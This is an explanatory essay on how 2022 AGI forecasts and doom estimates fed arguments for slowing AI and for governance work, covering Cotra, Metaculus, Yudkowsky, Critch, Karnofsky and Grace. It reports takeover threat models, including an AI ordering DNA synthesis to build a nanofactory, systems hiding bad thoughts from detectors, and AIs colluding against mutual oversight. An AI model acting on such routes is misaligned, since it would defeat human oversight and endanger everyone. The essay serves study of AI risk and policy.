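# How the AI Alarm of 2022 Led to Arguments for Slowing AI and to More Governance Work

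## The forecasts, warnings and plans of 2022

During 2022, many people who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) came to expect very capable systems years earlier than they had before, and a few thought such systems would almost certainly kill everyone. By the end of the year, several people in the field, most prominently the researcher Katja Grace, argued that deliberately slowing AI deserved serious thought. More people also turned to AI governance, the study and making of laws, company policies, standards and international agreements on AI. The researchers, funders and writers concerned with AI risk form a loose network called the AI safety community. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Much of the community's debate takes place on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded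 in 2009.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the industrial revolution, even if it can't do everything a person can. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive, usually given as a median year (the year by which the forecaster gives even odds) or a set of probabilities by date. The definition of AGI is loose and forecasters interpret it differently, so two people with the same median year may be predicting quite different things.

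Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Alignment is a problem because developers train a modern system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing down its goals. A system that scores well in training may still pursue something unintended in a situation that training did not cover.

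### The usual plan before 2022

The usual plan was to solve alignment before anyone built AGI. People with the right skills did alignment research. They stayed on good terms with the companies building AI, since those companies would have to adopt whatever the researchers found, and they tried not to speed AI up themselves. Slowing AI was mostly not part of the plan. Many people thought the rewards for building AGI first were too large for anyone to hold back.

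The research part of the plan was in trouble well before the alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, began a new research push in 2017. As MIRI later recounted, Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". Even so, more alignment work remained the natural response to bad news. When the date in a prominent AGI forecast moved six years earlier in April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) concluded that people should prepare for short timelines, for example by accelerating alignment efforts as far as possible.

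### How far timelines moved

That same month, Gaensbauer (2022) complained in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* that several hundred longtermists (effective altruists who give great weight to the far future) seemed to have become confident that AI smarter than humans was close, but almost none of them gave a number. Ajeya Cotra gave numbers both before and after this complaint.

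Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and when somebody could afford it. She used estimates of the brain's computation to guess how large a network would have to be. She then estimated the amount of training from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. The cost of that much training falls over time as chips and methods improve, while the largest sum anyone will spend on one project rises. The forecast depends on when that sum is enough to cover the cost.

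Nobody knew which biological quantity was the right guide, so Cotra divided the weight among several. An answer to Gaensbauer's question lists the weights. Three versions based on brain-sized networks got 20%, 30% and 15%, for systems that had to learn from short, medium and long tasks respectively. The amount of computation a person performs in a lifetime got 5%, the computation of all evolutionary history got 10%, and a version based on the size of the genome got 10%. The median was about 2050.

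In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update with effective altruists in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier figure for 2036 was 15%, so her near-term probabilities moved proportionally much more than her median.

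Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI system would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If the field were ten years from producing an AI scientist and AI developers suddenly made it ten times faster, the wait would fall to one year. Writing and testing code also gives quick feedback, so the short-task version of her model, which needed less computation for training, looked more plausible. Some evidence pointed the other way. For instance, she was surprised that companies had not commercialised language models more vigorously.

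Cotra described these changes as a gradual drift over two years and expected her numbers to keep moving. Some readers found the numbers odd, because the probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only 1 point a year through the 2040s. Cotra defended the general pattern, though not the exact numbers. She argued that spending on training was growing unsustainably fast, so the chance per year should fall once money ran short. Another reader objected that her report had not tried to model outside events that halt research. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, the reader argued, every forecast of this kind would have left out the most important variable.

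According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the report's assumptions held up well against its critics, but its date in the 2050s now seems implausibly late.

### The Metaculus questions

The other much-quoted numbers came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a community median, with no money at stake. Two of its questions were about AGI.

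The weaker one concerned the date when "weakly general AI" would become publicly known. To count, a single system had to manage four tasks. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a forecasting column on Astral Codex Ten, summarizes these as passing a version of the Turing test (conversing well enough to seem human), scoring well on the SAT (the American college admission exam), and playing video games. Ryan Carey, commenting under Leong's post, warned that AI had already almost solved the four tasks and that a system that could do them might still fall well short of automating all human work.

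The stronger question, on "general AI", set harder conditions, so its median forecast was later. On 20 April 2022 the median was 2045, compared with 2032 for the weaker question. The middle half of forecasts on the stronger question ran from 2032 to 2067.

The weaker question caused the stir that April. The first three readings below come from Leong's post and its comments, and the rest come from a blogger's dated notes in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

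| Date of reading | Median for "weakly general AI" |
| --- | --- |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 (the high point) |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The forecast moved fifteen years earlier in the six months or so after October 2021, but this returned it to about where it had been in August 2020. The June and December forecasts, of 2029 and 2027, are better evidence of a real change because both dates are earlier than any forecast in 2020.

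The April drop followed three releases within a couple of weeks: PaLM, a large language model from Google; DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose paper suggested that developers had been training their systems inefficiently. *Mantic Monday* expressed doubt that these were bigger news than four or five other advances of the previous decade, none of which had halved the remaining wait.

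The drop in the median may also have had more mundane causes. The number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and one commenter on Leong's post pointed out that newcomers with short timelines could lower the median even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. Another wondered whether the newcomers were reacting to the papers or to panic on LessWrong. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* raised the related worry of an information cascade, in which members of a small group take one another's alarm as evidence. If so, the forecast would partly reflect the group's existing alarm.

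The next fall had a more specific cause for at least one participant. In May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that handled both language and games. This forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine the two, and moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 after Gato's release. The change was a sensible response to the question as written, though it is weaker evidence about AGI in any fuller sense. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, but as far as the blogger could tell, the launch had barely moved the median by 9 December.

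The median forecast for the stronger question followed a similar path. A plot in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* shows it drifting later throughout 2021 and then moving sharply earlier. One reader instead interpreted the plot as a single large correction in early 2022 with little trend afterward.

### The calmer superforecasters

Not everyone changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on shorter-range questions. Participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results as of 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

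One question asked for the date of a single AI system that could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with judges trying to catch it out
- answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

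These conditions were harder to meet than those of the weaker Metaculus question and easier than those of the stronger one. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger one. The superforecasters' median was thus twenty years later than the Metaculus forecast for the stronger question, even though that question was harder to satisfy. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a well-known writer on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

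A survey after the tournament produced later dates still. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by then, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. This fits poorly with the same group's 3% chance of such growth by 2100, since the probability by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability by 2070. Hadshar adds that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. The tournament is still a useful check on the cascade worry, because it shows that practised forecasters outside the AI safety community could look at much the same evidence in 2022 without becoming alarmed.

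Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) presented the AI Futures Project's latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. They all expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%.

### The chance of doom

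Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. A person's chance of doom, often written P(doom), is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may have a lower P(doom) than someone who expects it in 2080. The two estimates are linked mainly through the time left for alignment research, so people who think alignment is hard but solvable usually worry more if their timelines are shorter.

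Yudkowsky worried far more about alignment than about dates. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He called it obvious in the opening that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). The April Fools' Day date caused some confusion, but only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he put humanity's chance of survival at 0% in that post.

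The post also advised readers on how to work when the odds are that bad. A reply on LessWrong, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the recommendation as maximising the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and every doubling of the odds adds the same amount. Raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, so people who expect to fail still have something worth doing. Yudkowsky also warned against telling strategic falsehoods and against assuming something optimistic merely because the pessimistic view leaves no hope. The reply accepted the goal for the sake of argument but objected to the mindset as depressing and likely to make people less effective.

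Yudkowsky gave his reasons for pessimism in June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of some forty numbered points. He would count it as a success if a powerful AGI did one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people would solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

He argues that they will get neither. Training does not stop at the human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, passed all human knowledge of Go within about a day of playing against itself. A system far beyond human ability could overpower humanity even with quite limited means of acting on the world. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which assemble into the first stage of a tiny factory. Researchers can learn from the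 failures of weaker systems, but the first serious failure of a system that strong would leave nobody to learn from it, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

It also has to work far outside the conditions of training. Developers can safely train a system only while it is too weak to do great harm, and must then hope that its good behaviour carries over once it is strong. Yudkowsky expected that it would not, citing human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet their descendants use contraception. He thought skills carry over better than goals, because failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely happened to match the training signal. He also argued that inspecting the system's internals would not solve the problem. Nobody could read the numbers well enough to tell whether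 a system was plotting, and training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches the system to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Two points in the list concern restraint. Yudkowsky argued that humanity cannot just decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He wrote that if the leading developer can destroy the world today, five others will be able to in two years. Even if all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He argued that building something weak and safe would not help either, because a less careful developer would build the dangerous version a few months later. His solution was a "pivotal act", a single large intervention by an aligned AGI that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. His deliberately overstated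 example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI.

Much of this depends on how sharply systems that can fail safely differ from systems that cannot. If early AGI misbehaves mildly, and the repairs still work in stronger successors, the critical try is not really a first try. Yudkowsky answered that many problems appear only at the dangerous level, and that several are likely to appear at once. There is little evidence for that. Evolution is a single case, as he acknowledged, and it differs from neural network training in ways that might matter. Some readers complained that he stated his conclusions at length without laying out a full model that led to them.

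Most people working full time on alignment put the chance of doom far below Yudkowsky's figure, as did machine-learning researchers in general. Grace, whose project AI Impacts surveyed them in 2022, reports that the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at between 5 and 10%, depending on the wording. In the tournament, superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most questions about catastrophe, and the gap was widest on AI.

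## What shorter timelines and a higher chance of doom imply for strategy

In 2022, people who were about equally alarmed by AI recommended very different strategies. Some wanted more alignment research, some planned in detail for the next few years, some hoped a careful group would build AGI first and use it to stop everyone else, and some wanted to slow AI down. A short timeline and a high P(doom) are compatible with all four. Choosing between them also requires a view on how hard alignment is, especially how much another year of work would improve the odds of solving it.

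P(doom) is a poor substitute for that view because it mixes the difficulty of alignment with the time available, how careful developers are, and the harm an unaligned system could do. Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance that researchers won't solve alignment in time. The first thinks the problem is moderately hard and AGI is ten years away, while the second thinks the problem is much harder but AGI is thirty years away. An extra year should matter about three times as much to the first person (see the arithmetic below).

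### From alarm to slowing, step by step

Spelled out, the argument for slowing looks something like this:

1. AGI is likely to arrive before researchers know how to align it.
2. An unaligned AGI would probably cause a catastrophe.
3. More time would make that catastrophe less likely.
4. People can get a useful amount of extra time if they try.
5. The extra time is worth more than it costs, and more than anything else the same people could achieve.

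Each step of this argument is open to dispute. Forecasts of AGI differed by decades in 2022. If the less alarmed superforecasters were right, alignment researchers may finish their work without any help, and a slowdown in the 2020s would use a lot of political effort on systems that pose little danger.

The harm from an unaligned system is uncertain too. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered a case in which a company could build transformative AI within a year. Even then, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He thought the most confident pessimists pictured a sudden jump to systems far beyond their human supervisors, while many optimists pictured small steps, with each trusted system helping to train a slightly stronger one. He found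 it plausible that developers could keep the steps small, even after a sudden breakthrough. They could, for example, run the new method on less computing power to get a weaker system.

Slowing AI makes catastrophe less likely only if people use the extra time to find protections. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI, distinguishes the danger of running a system, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months. Without new protections, it therefore adds to the danger of running systems and leaves the danger of training them unchanged. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

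Yudkowsky's main objection was that people could not get much extra time. He expected restraint by the leading developers to gain a year or two at most.

Waiting also has risks, since advanced AI might remove other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily the model made it rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a far higher acceptable risk by counting only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* then gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%.

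That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same calculation would put the limit at one third. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss is the main reason many longtermists worry about extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he is one of the people Bostrom counts. But in *full speed ahead* he called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and worried that the race to superintelligence would kill him before he reached 65.

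### What an extra year is worth

To illustrate how beliefs about timing and difficulty interact, suppose the chance that researchers solve alignment within *T* years is 1 − exp(−*rT*), where *r* is their rate of progress. At an invented rate of *r* = 0.05, researchers who have not yet solved it have about a 5% chance of doing so in the next year.

One added year raises the chance of success by exp(−*rT*) × (1 − exp(−*r*)). The first factor is the chance that researchers would not have found the solution in time without the added year, and the second is the chance that they would then find it during that year.

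| Rate of progress (*r*) | Years until AGI (*T*) | Chance of a solution in time | Gain from one added year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99.3% | 0.3 points |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39.3% | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 30 | 77.7% | 1.1 points |
| 0.0167 | 30 | 39.4% | 1.0 point |
| 0.002 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.2 points |

At *r* = 0.05, a year is nearly three times as valuable with AGI ten years away as with it thirty years away, because over thirty years the researchers will probably have finished anyway. The two people who expected failure with 60% probability correspond to the rows with a success rate of about 39%. Although they have the same P(doom), a year is worth 3.0 points to one and 1.0 to the other.

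An extra year helps little if alignment is either very easy or very hard. At *r* = 0.002, the chance of failure is 98%, and one more year barely changes it. Someone with this view should care less about a one-year delay than someone who puts the chance of failure at 60%. Extreme pessimism about alignment therefore favours either a very long halt or none, since a thirty-year halt would add 5.7 points to the chance of success, nearly quadrupling it.

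How long a halt should last depends on what else could go wrong during it. In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation each year, so *m* = 0.005, and let *r* be the yearly rate of finding a safety solution. The chance of surviving until year *T* and having a solution by then is exp(−*mT*) × (1 − exp(−*rT*)), which peaks at *T* = ln(1 + *r*/*m*)/*r*. With *r* = 0.05, the best date is 48 years away and the chance of success is 72%. With *r* = 0.002, it is 168 years away and the chance of success is only 12%. It is hard to imagine any ban lasting that long, so the belief that safety progress is slow could lead one person to demand an indefinite halt and another to give up on delay.

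A short delay looks better to an extreme pessimist when judged by the log odds of survival, Yudkowsky's own measure, which *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* describes. With AGI ten years away, an added year raises the odds of success by similar proportions, 13% at *r* = 0.05 and 10% at *r* = 0.002, although failure remains almost certain in the harder case.

The formula is crude because it assumes a constant rate of progress. Researchers might learn faster once they have more capable systems to study, or more slowly if a halt stops anyone from building them. If the rate halved during the added year, the gain would fall from 3.0 points to 1.5.

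Bostrom found a broadly similar pattern in a more detailed model. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favoured an early launch. The longest waits came in between, and most were under ten years. With an extremely high starting risk and no safety progress, the best choice was never to launch. For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that the delay comes when researchers can learn the most from it.

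Gan calculates how much time the leading developer would have for the last stretch of development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Using the AI Futures Project's estimates, this stretch would take 18 months at full speed. The leader could delay by about 12 months before a rival caught up, giving it about 30 months in all.

Without new protections, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1% catastrophe risk per month allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet that limit. This takes about 17 months if the developer spends all its computing power on safety and research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. If research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, which is longer than the time available. The project's judgments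 are informed guesses, so a regulator could not know in advance which case applied.

### What people proposed to do with a year or two

Yudkowsky expected any delay to be short because weaker groups would soon be able to build AGI too. *AGI Ruin* estimated that they would catch up in two years. In a passage of his "death with dignity" post that *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes, he imagined DeepMind and Anthropic both backing off, and guessed that Facebook's AI laboratory would then cause the catastrophe about a year later.

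He also thought that more time would solve only part of the problem, because succeeding on the first critical try would be very hard even with unlimited time.

Later estimates of the available delay are close to his. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, a leader that pauses alone is overtaken after about 12 months. This is weak confirmation, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued in 2026 for slowing down because it could allow a year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The disagreement is therefore more about what people could do with the delay than about its length.

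Yudkowsky's own solution, the pivotal act, favours speed, because the careful group must build AGI before anyone else if the first safe AGI has to stop all the unsafe ones. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had criticised this idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), published in April, two months before *AGI Ruin*. He had heard dozens of people argue that AGI could kill everyone unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

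Critch accepted both premises but not the conclusion, because the first group need not act alone. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation that covers everyone.

Critch also expected the intention itself to cause harm long before anyone acted on it. A company that plans to sabotage or threaten its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with them, and as the company grows its staff will start to distrust one another. Competitors may hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to win the race. If the company does build a powerful system, it will be under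 pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. Critch wanted humanity to have some means of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to be the ones preparing it.

One reader replied that the disagreement came from deeper pessimism about institutions, not from a fallacy. People who favour a pivotal act don't believe they can persuade the United Nations to care, so telling them that this is the UN's job doesn't help. That does seem to be the main disagreement. Critch's objections show that the plan has serious drawbacks, but someone who thinks regulation has almost no chance of working may accept those drawbacks. Another reader said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability. Critch's sequel in June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed changing course through many acts by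 many people and institutions. This would require more coordination than a single act, but might involve less extreme risks.

Karnofsky planned for a delay about as short as Yudkowsky's but was more hopeful about using it. His method, which he called nearcasting, was to answer strategic questions as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world much like today's. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma could build transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy it. Magma's own system might take over if the company went ahead, but a less careful developer might deploy one instead if Magma held back.

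Karnofsky wanted Magma to use its lead to build systems safe enough to do alignment research, repair security holes before a hostile AI exploited them, and help governments monitor one another's projects. If enough safe systems were guarding the economy, an unsafe one might not be fatal, so Magma would not necessarily have to shut down every other project by force.

To keep its own systems safe, Magma would train them to expose one another's mistakes and deceptions. It would also search for situations in which they misbehaved and try to read their internal states. Karnofsky did not think these measures were sure to work, because the systems might collude, or people might be unable to judge which of two disagreeing AIs was right. Some precautions are also slow. An AI might find individual security flaws quickly, but developing a secure operating system could take much longer.

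Under this plan, if tests showed a serious danger, Magma would also use the evidence to argue for slowing all AI development. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin he still put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50% even if humanity remains reckless.

Grace accepted that people probably can't avoid AGI forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She thought this could still be worthwhile, because research and policy work would continue in the meantime and relations between countries might improve. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did when Covid-19 was spreading in February 2020, so after one year of delay people might support several more.

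Grace also doubted that a year or two was the longest possible delay, since regulation and public distaste often hold things back for much longer. She argued that Yudkowsky's estimate assumes a world full of groups that either want to destroy it or are badly mistaken about the danger. This criticism is fair, but a single mistaken group with enough computing power could end the delay. Yudkowsky saw Facebook's AI laboratory as a candidate, because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

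### Less time for laws to take effect

Short timelines make each added year more valuable, but they make it harder to add years by law. Legislators have to agree on a bill, officials have to write the detailed rules, and companies need time to comply. An international agreement usually takes even longer, because each country wants a way to check on the others.

The effect can be large. Suppose again that *r* is 0.05, an invented rate, and that a law takes five years to come into force and then halves the speed of AI progress. If AGI would have arrived in ten years without the law, the last five years of progress take ten instead, and the chance of solving alignment in time rises by 13 percentage points. If AGI would have arrived in six years, the law delays it by one year and raises the chance by 3.6 points. If AGI would have arrived in five years or less, the law comes too late to have any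 effect.

A government that waits for clear evidence may have very little time left to act. Gan uses an estimate of 18 months between automated software engineering and AI that beats top experts, and many laws take longer than that to pass and enforce.

People with short timelines therefore have reason to prepare laws well before there is political demand for them. A reader of Critch's post used Covid-19 to argue that a shock doesn't make politicians smarter but may change their priorities. Vaccine developers could have won approval much faster if they had already met the regulators, built the factories and designed emergency trials. Another option is to start with measures that need no legislation. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

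## What counts as slowing AI

The company leaders Grace hoped to convince could slow AI by training fewer large models, publishing less of their research, or withholding finished models from the public. Not everyone would call all of these slowing AI, and some of the disagreement about whether to slow AI comes from people picturing different actions.

Slowing AI means any action meant to make dangerous AI arrive later, including rules that halt some work until somebody shows it to be safe. A recession that cuts AI budgets doesn't count, even if it delays AI by years, because the delay isn't intentional. The definition also leaves out most kinds of AI. Cancelling a program that reads medical scans wouldn't count, because few people expect such a program to wipe out humanity. Cancelling it might even free up chips for more dangerous AI.

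### Grace's three senses

Grace used "slowing down dangerous AI" to mean any of three changes. Progress could slow across the whole field, for instance because funding declined. People and money could move out of work that leads more directly to dangerous systems, perhaps because of growing worry about very large models. Or researchers could halt a category of work until they were very confident it was safe, which might mean forever if the systems were inherently unsafe.

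These changes can happen separately. A general fall in funding slows harmless systems and alignment research as well as dangerous systems. Moving people between projects might not slow the field as a whole. Halting one category of AI can leave most of the industry unaffected. For example, *Close the Gates* (2023) proposes keeping general-purpose AI below superhuman level. It argues that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from the remaining systems, and could still decide to go further later, carefully and "as a species".

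Grace's senses describe results, whereas the definition above also requires a motive. She did say she meant to include actions aimed at slowness itself and actions that require safety before a specific development, since the latter also imply slower progress. Like the definition above, LessWrong's community-written reference page *Slowing Down AI* defines the term by its aim of giving safety research and governance more time.

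### Pauses, bans and delayed releases

Grace thought the AI safety community already put a lot of thought into not speeding AI up, but that active work to slow it now, described as such, was missing. The difference is a little blurry, since her list of ways to slow AI begins with not devoting your life or millions of dollars to advancing it. A graduate who turns down a job at an AI company changes very little if the next candidate is nearly as good, but a senior researcher who leaves in the middle of a project may delay it if the company can't replace them.

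Differential progress means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It only partly overlaps with moving effort away from risky work, though Grace treats the two as the same. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away and the protection against it is fifteen years away. Doubling the pace of safety research would bring the protection in seven and a half years, before the dangerous system, which would still arrive in ten. This would be differential progress without any slowing. If the extra safety researchers came from capabilities research, the dangerous system might also arrive later.

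A timed pause stops some work for a fixed period, such as six months, after which it can restart even if nobody has made it safer. Work can also be halted until it is shown to be safe, or banned permanently. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities, points out that earlier calls for a temporary moratorium were not tied to such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, a view that does not commit anyone to a pause on a particular date.

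Slowing AI can mean letting progress continue at a lower speed, without any pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends doing this with adjustable limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research and a tax on deploying systems above a certain level of capability.

Delaying only a model's release changes when customers get it. The company can still use the model to write code or help train the next one, so a dangerous system may be built just as soon, although the public sees it later.

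### Who could do it

Grace listed eleven forms that slowing AI could take, partly to show that it needn't mean terrorism or a utopian world agreement. Most of the eleven are actions for particular groups of people to take.

| Who acts | What they could do |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers | Refuse work they think could kill everyone, preferably together; draw up precautions for situations they define in advance |
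| Funders | Stop paying for risky work; pay for understanding systems before enlarging them |
| AI companies | Publish less that helps competitors; agree on when to vet, change or pause experiments |
| Publishers | Check a result and record who found it first, but hold back the details |
| Chip suppliers | Choose not to make or sell some chips for AI |
| Legislators | Regulate the production and trade of chips; pass national laws on AI |
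| The public | Criticise risky work, demonstrate the dangers, write articles and science fiction, organise people who are already worried |

Some of her suggestions apply to more than one of these groups. Anyone with enough money could buy up computing power to keep it from AI developers, or pay researchers to stop. People with no direct control could talk to those who have it. The publishing scheme has a precedent in the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany. Szilárd also suggested funding scientists who agreed to secrecy, to make up for the credit they would lose in the short term. Grace included this in her version but wasn't sure whether anyone had tried it.

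One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with many of Grace's points but thought that her examples didn't match her title. Cutting investment in computing power, persuading people to switch to safety work, restraining deployment, agreeing on good practice and raising the alarm are very different activities. Many were already happening, and some didn't seem to the commenter to slow AI at all. The commenter would have reserved "slowing AI" for reducing the rate at which the best or average AI improves, regardless of how it is deployed. On that view, much of the essay defended AI policy in general.

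Another reader objected that restraining deployment should slow AI by this stricter definition too, because it would reduce funding. The commenter replied that the link was weak, because chips had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, including demand from video games, and DeepMind was valuable to Google largely through less advanced products such as speech synthesis. The commenter conceded that this might change as more companies deployed powerful language models. It has changed. Several leading companies now earn most of their income by selling access to such models, so a long delay to release would probably leave them less to spend on the next model.

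The complaint about variety is fair, since a chip ban and a science-fiction novel share little except their purpose. But under the stricter definition, the recession would also count as slowing AI, even though nobody chose it.

### Hard cases

Companies often withhold papers to protect trade secrets. Grace proposes that they publish less to slow their competitors, which could mean withholding the same papers. The effect on competitors is the same, but only a company that wants to delay dangerous AI is slowing it in the sense defined above. Withholding a paper that would mainly have helped alignment researchers could make things worse.

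Hiring a capabilities researcher to do safety work is usually differential progress, because the new employer wants the safety work. It counts as slowing AI if part of the aim is to take the researcher off a dangerous project, but it slows that project only if the old employer can't easily replace them.

A safety test that holds up a release for a month affects only that release. If a bad result also requires the company to stop training stronger models until it fixes the problem, the test becomes part of a halt on unsafe work.

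Governments usually adopt export controls to keep an advantage over a rival. Limits on selling advanced chips to China slow Chinese developers, but a government that wants its own companies to go faster is not trying to delay dangerous AI. Export controls can also apply to finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use the models rather than stopping work on their successors.

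Grace thought ignorant regulators could still slow a broad field, since obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. A badly aimed law counts as slowing AI if lawmakers wanted it to slow dangerous AI, but a privacy law that happens to slow the whole industry does not. If a rule slows alignment research as much as everything else, alignment researchers gain little from the delay, although governments still have more time to prepare.

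Motives are hard to check from outside, and people often have several. *The history, epistemology and strategy*, an essay on technological restraint, describes a similar problem with technologies that nobody deployed, where historians can easily miss a decision to hold back or mistake its cause. So it helps to ask separately whether anyone meant to delay AI and whether AI came later.

### Speed is only one of the variables

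Stein-Perlman (2023) asked what levers each kind of actor has for slowing AI. Another post in the same series lists 22 variables that matter for slowing AI, including which companies slow down most, how many companies are near the front, how worried they are about the risk, relations between China and the West, and how much time is left for other disasters to happen first.

A shorter version that September reduced the list to four:

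- the time until someone deploys a critical system, meaning one that could cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned or carry out a pivotal act if aligned
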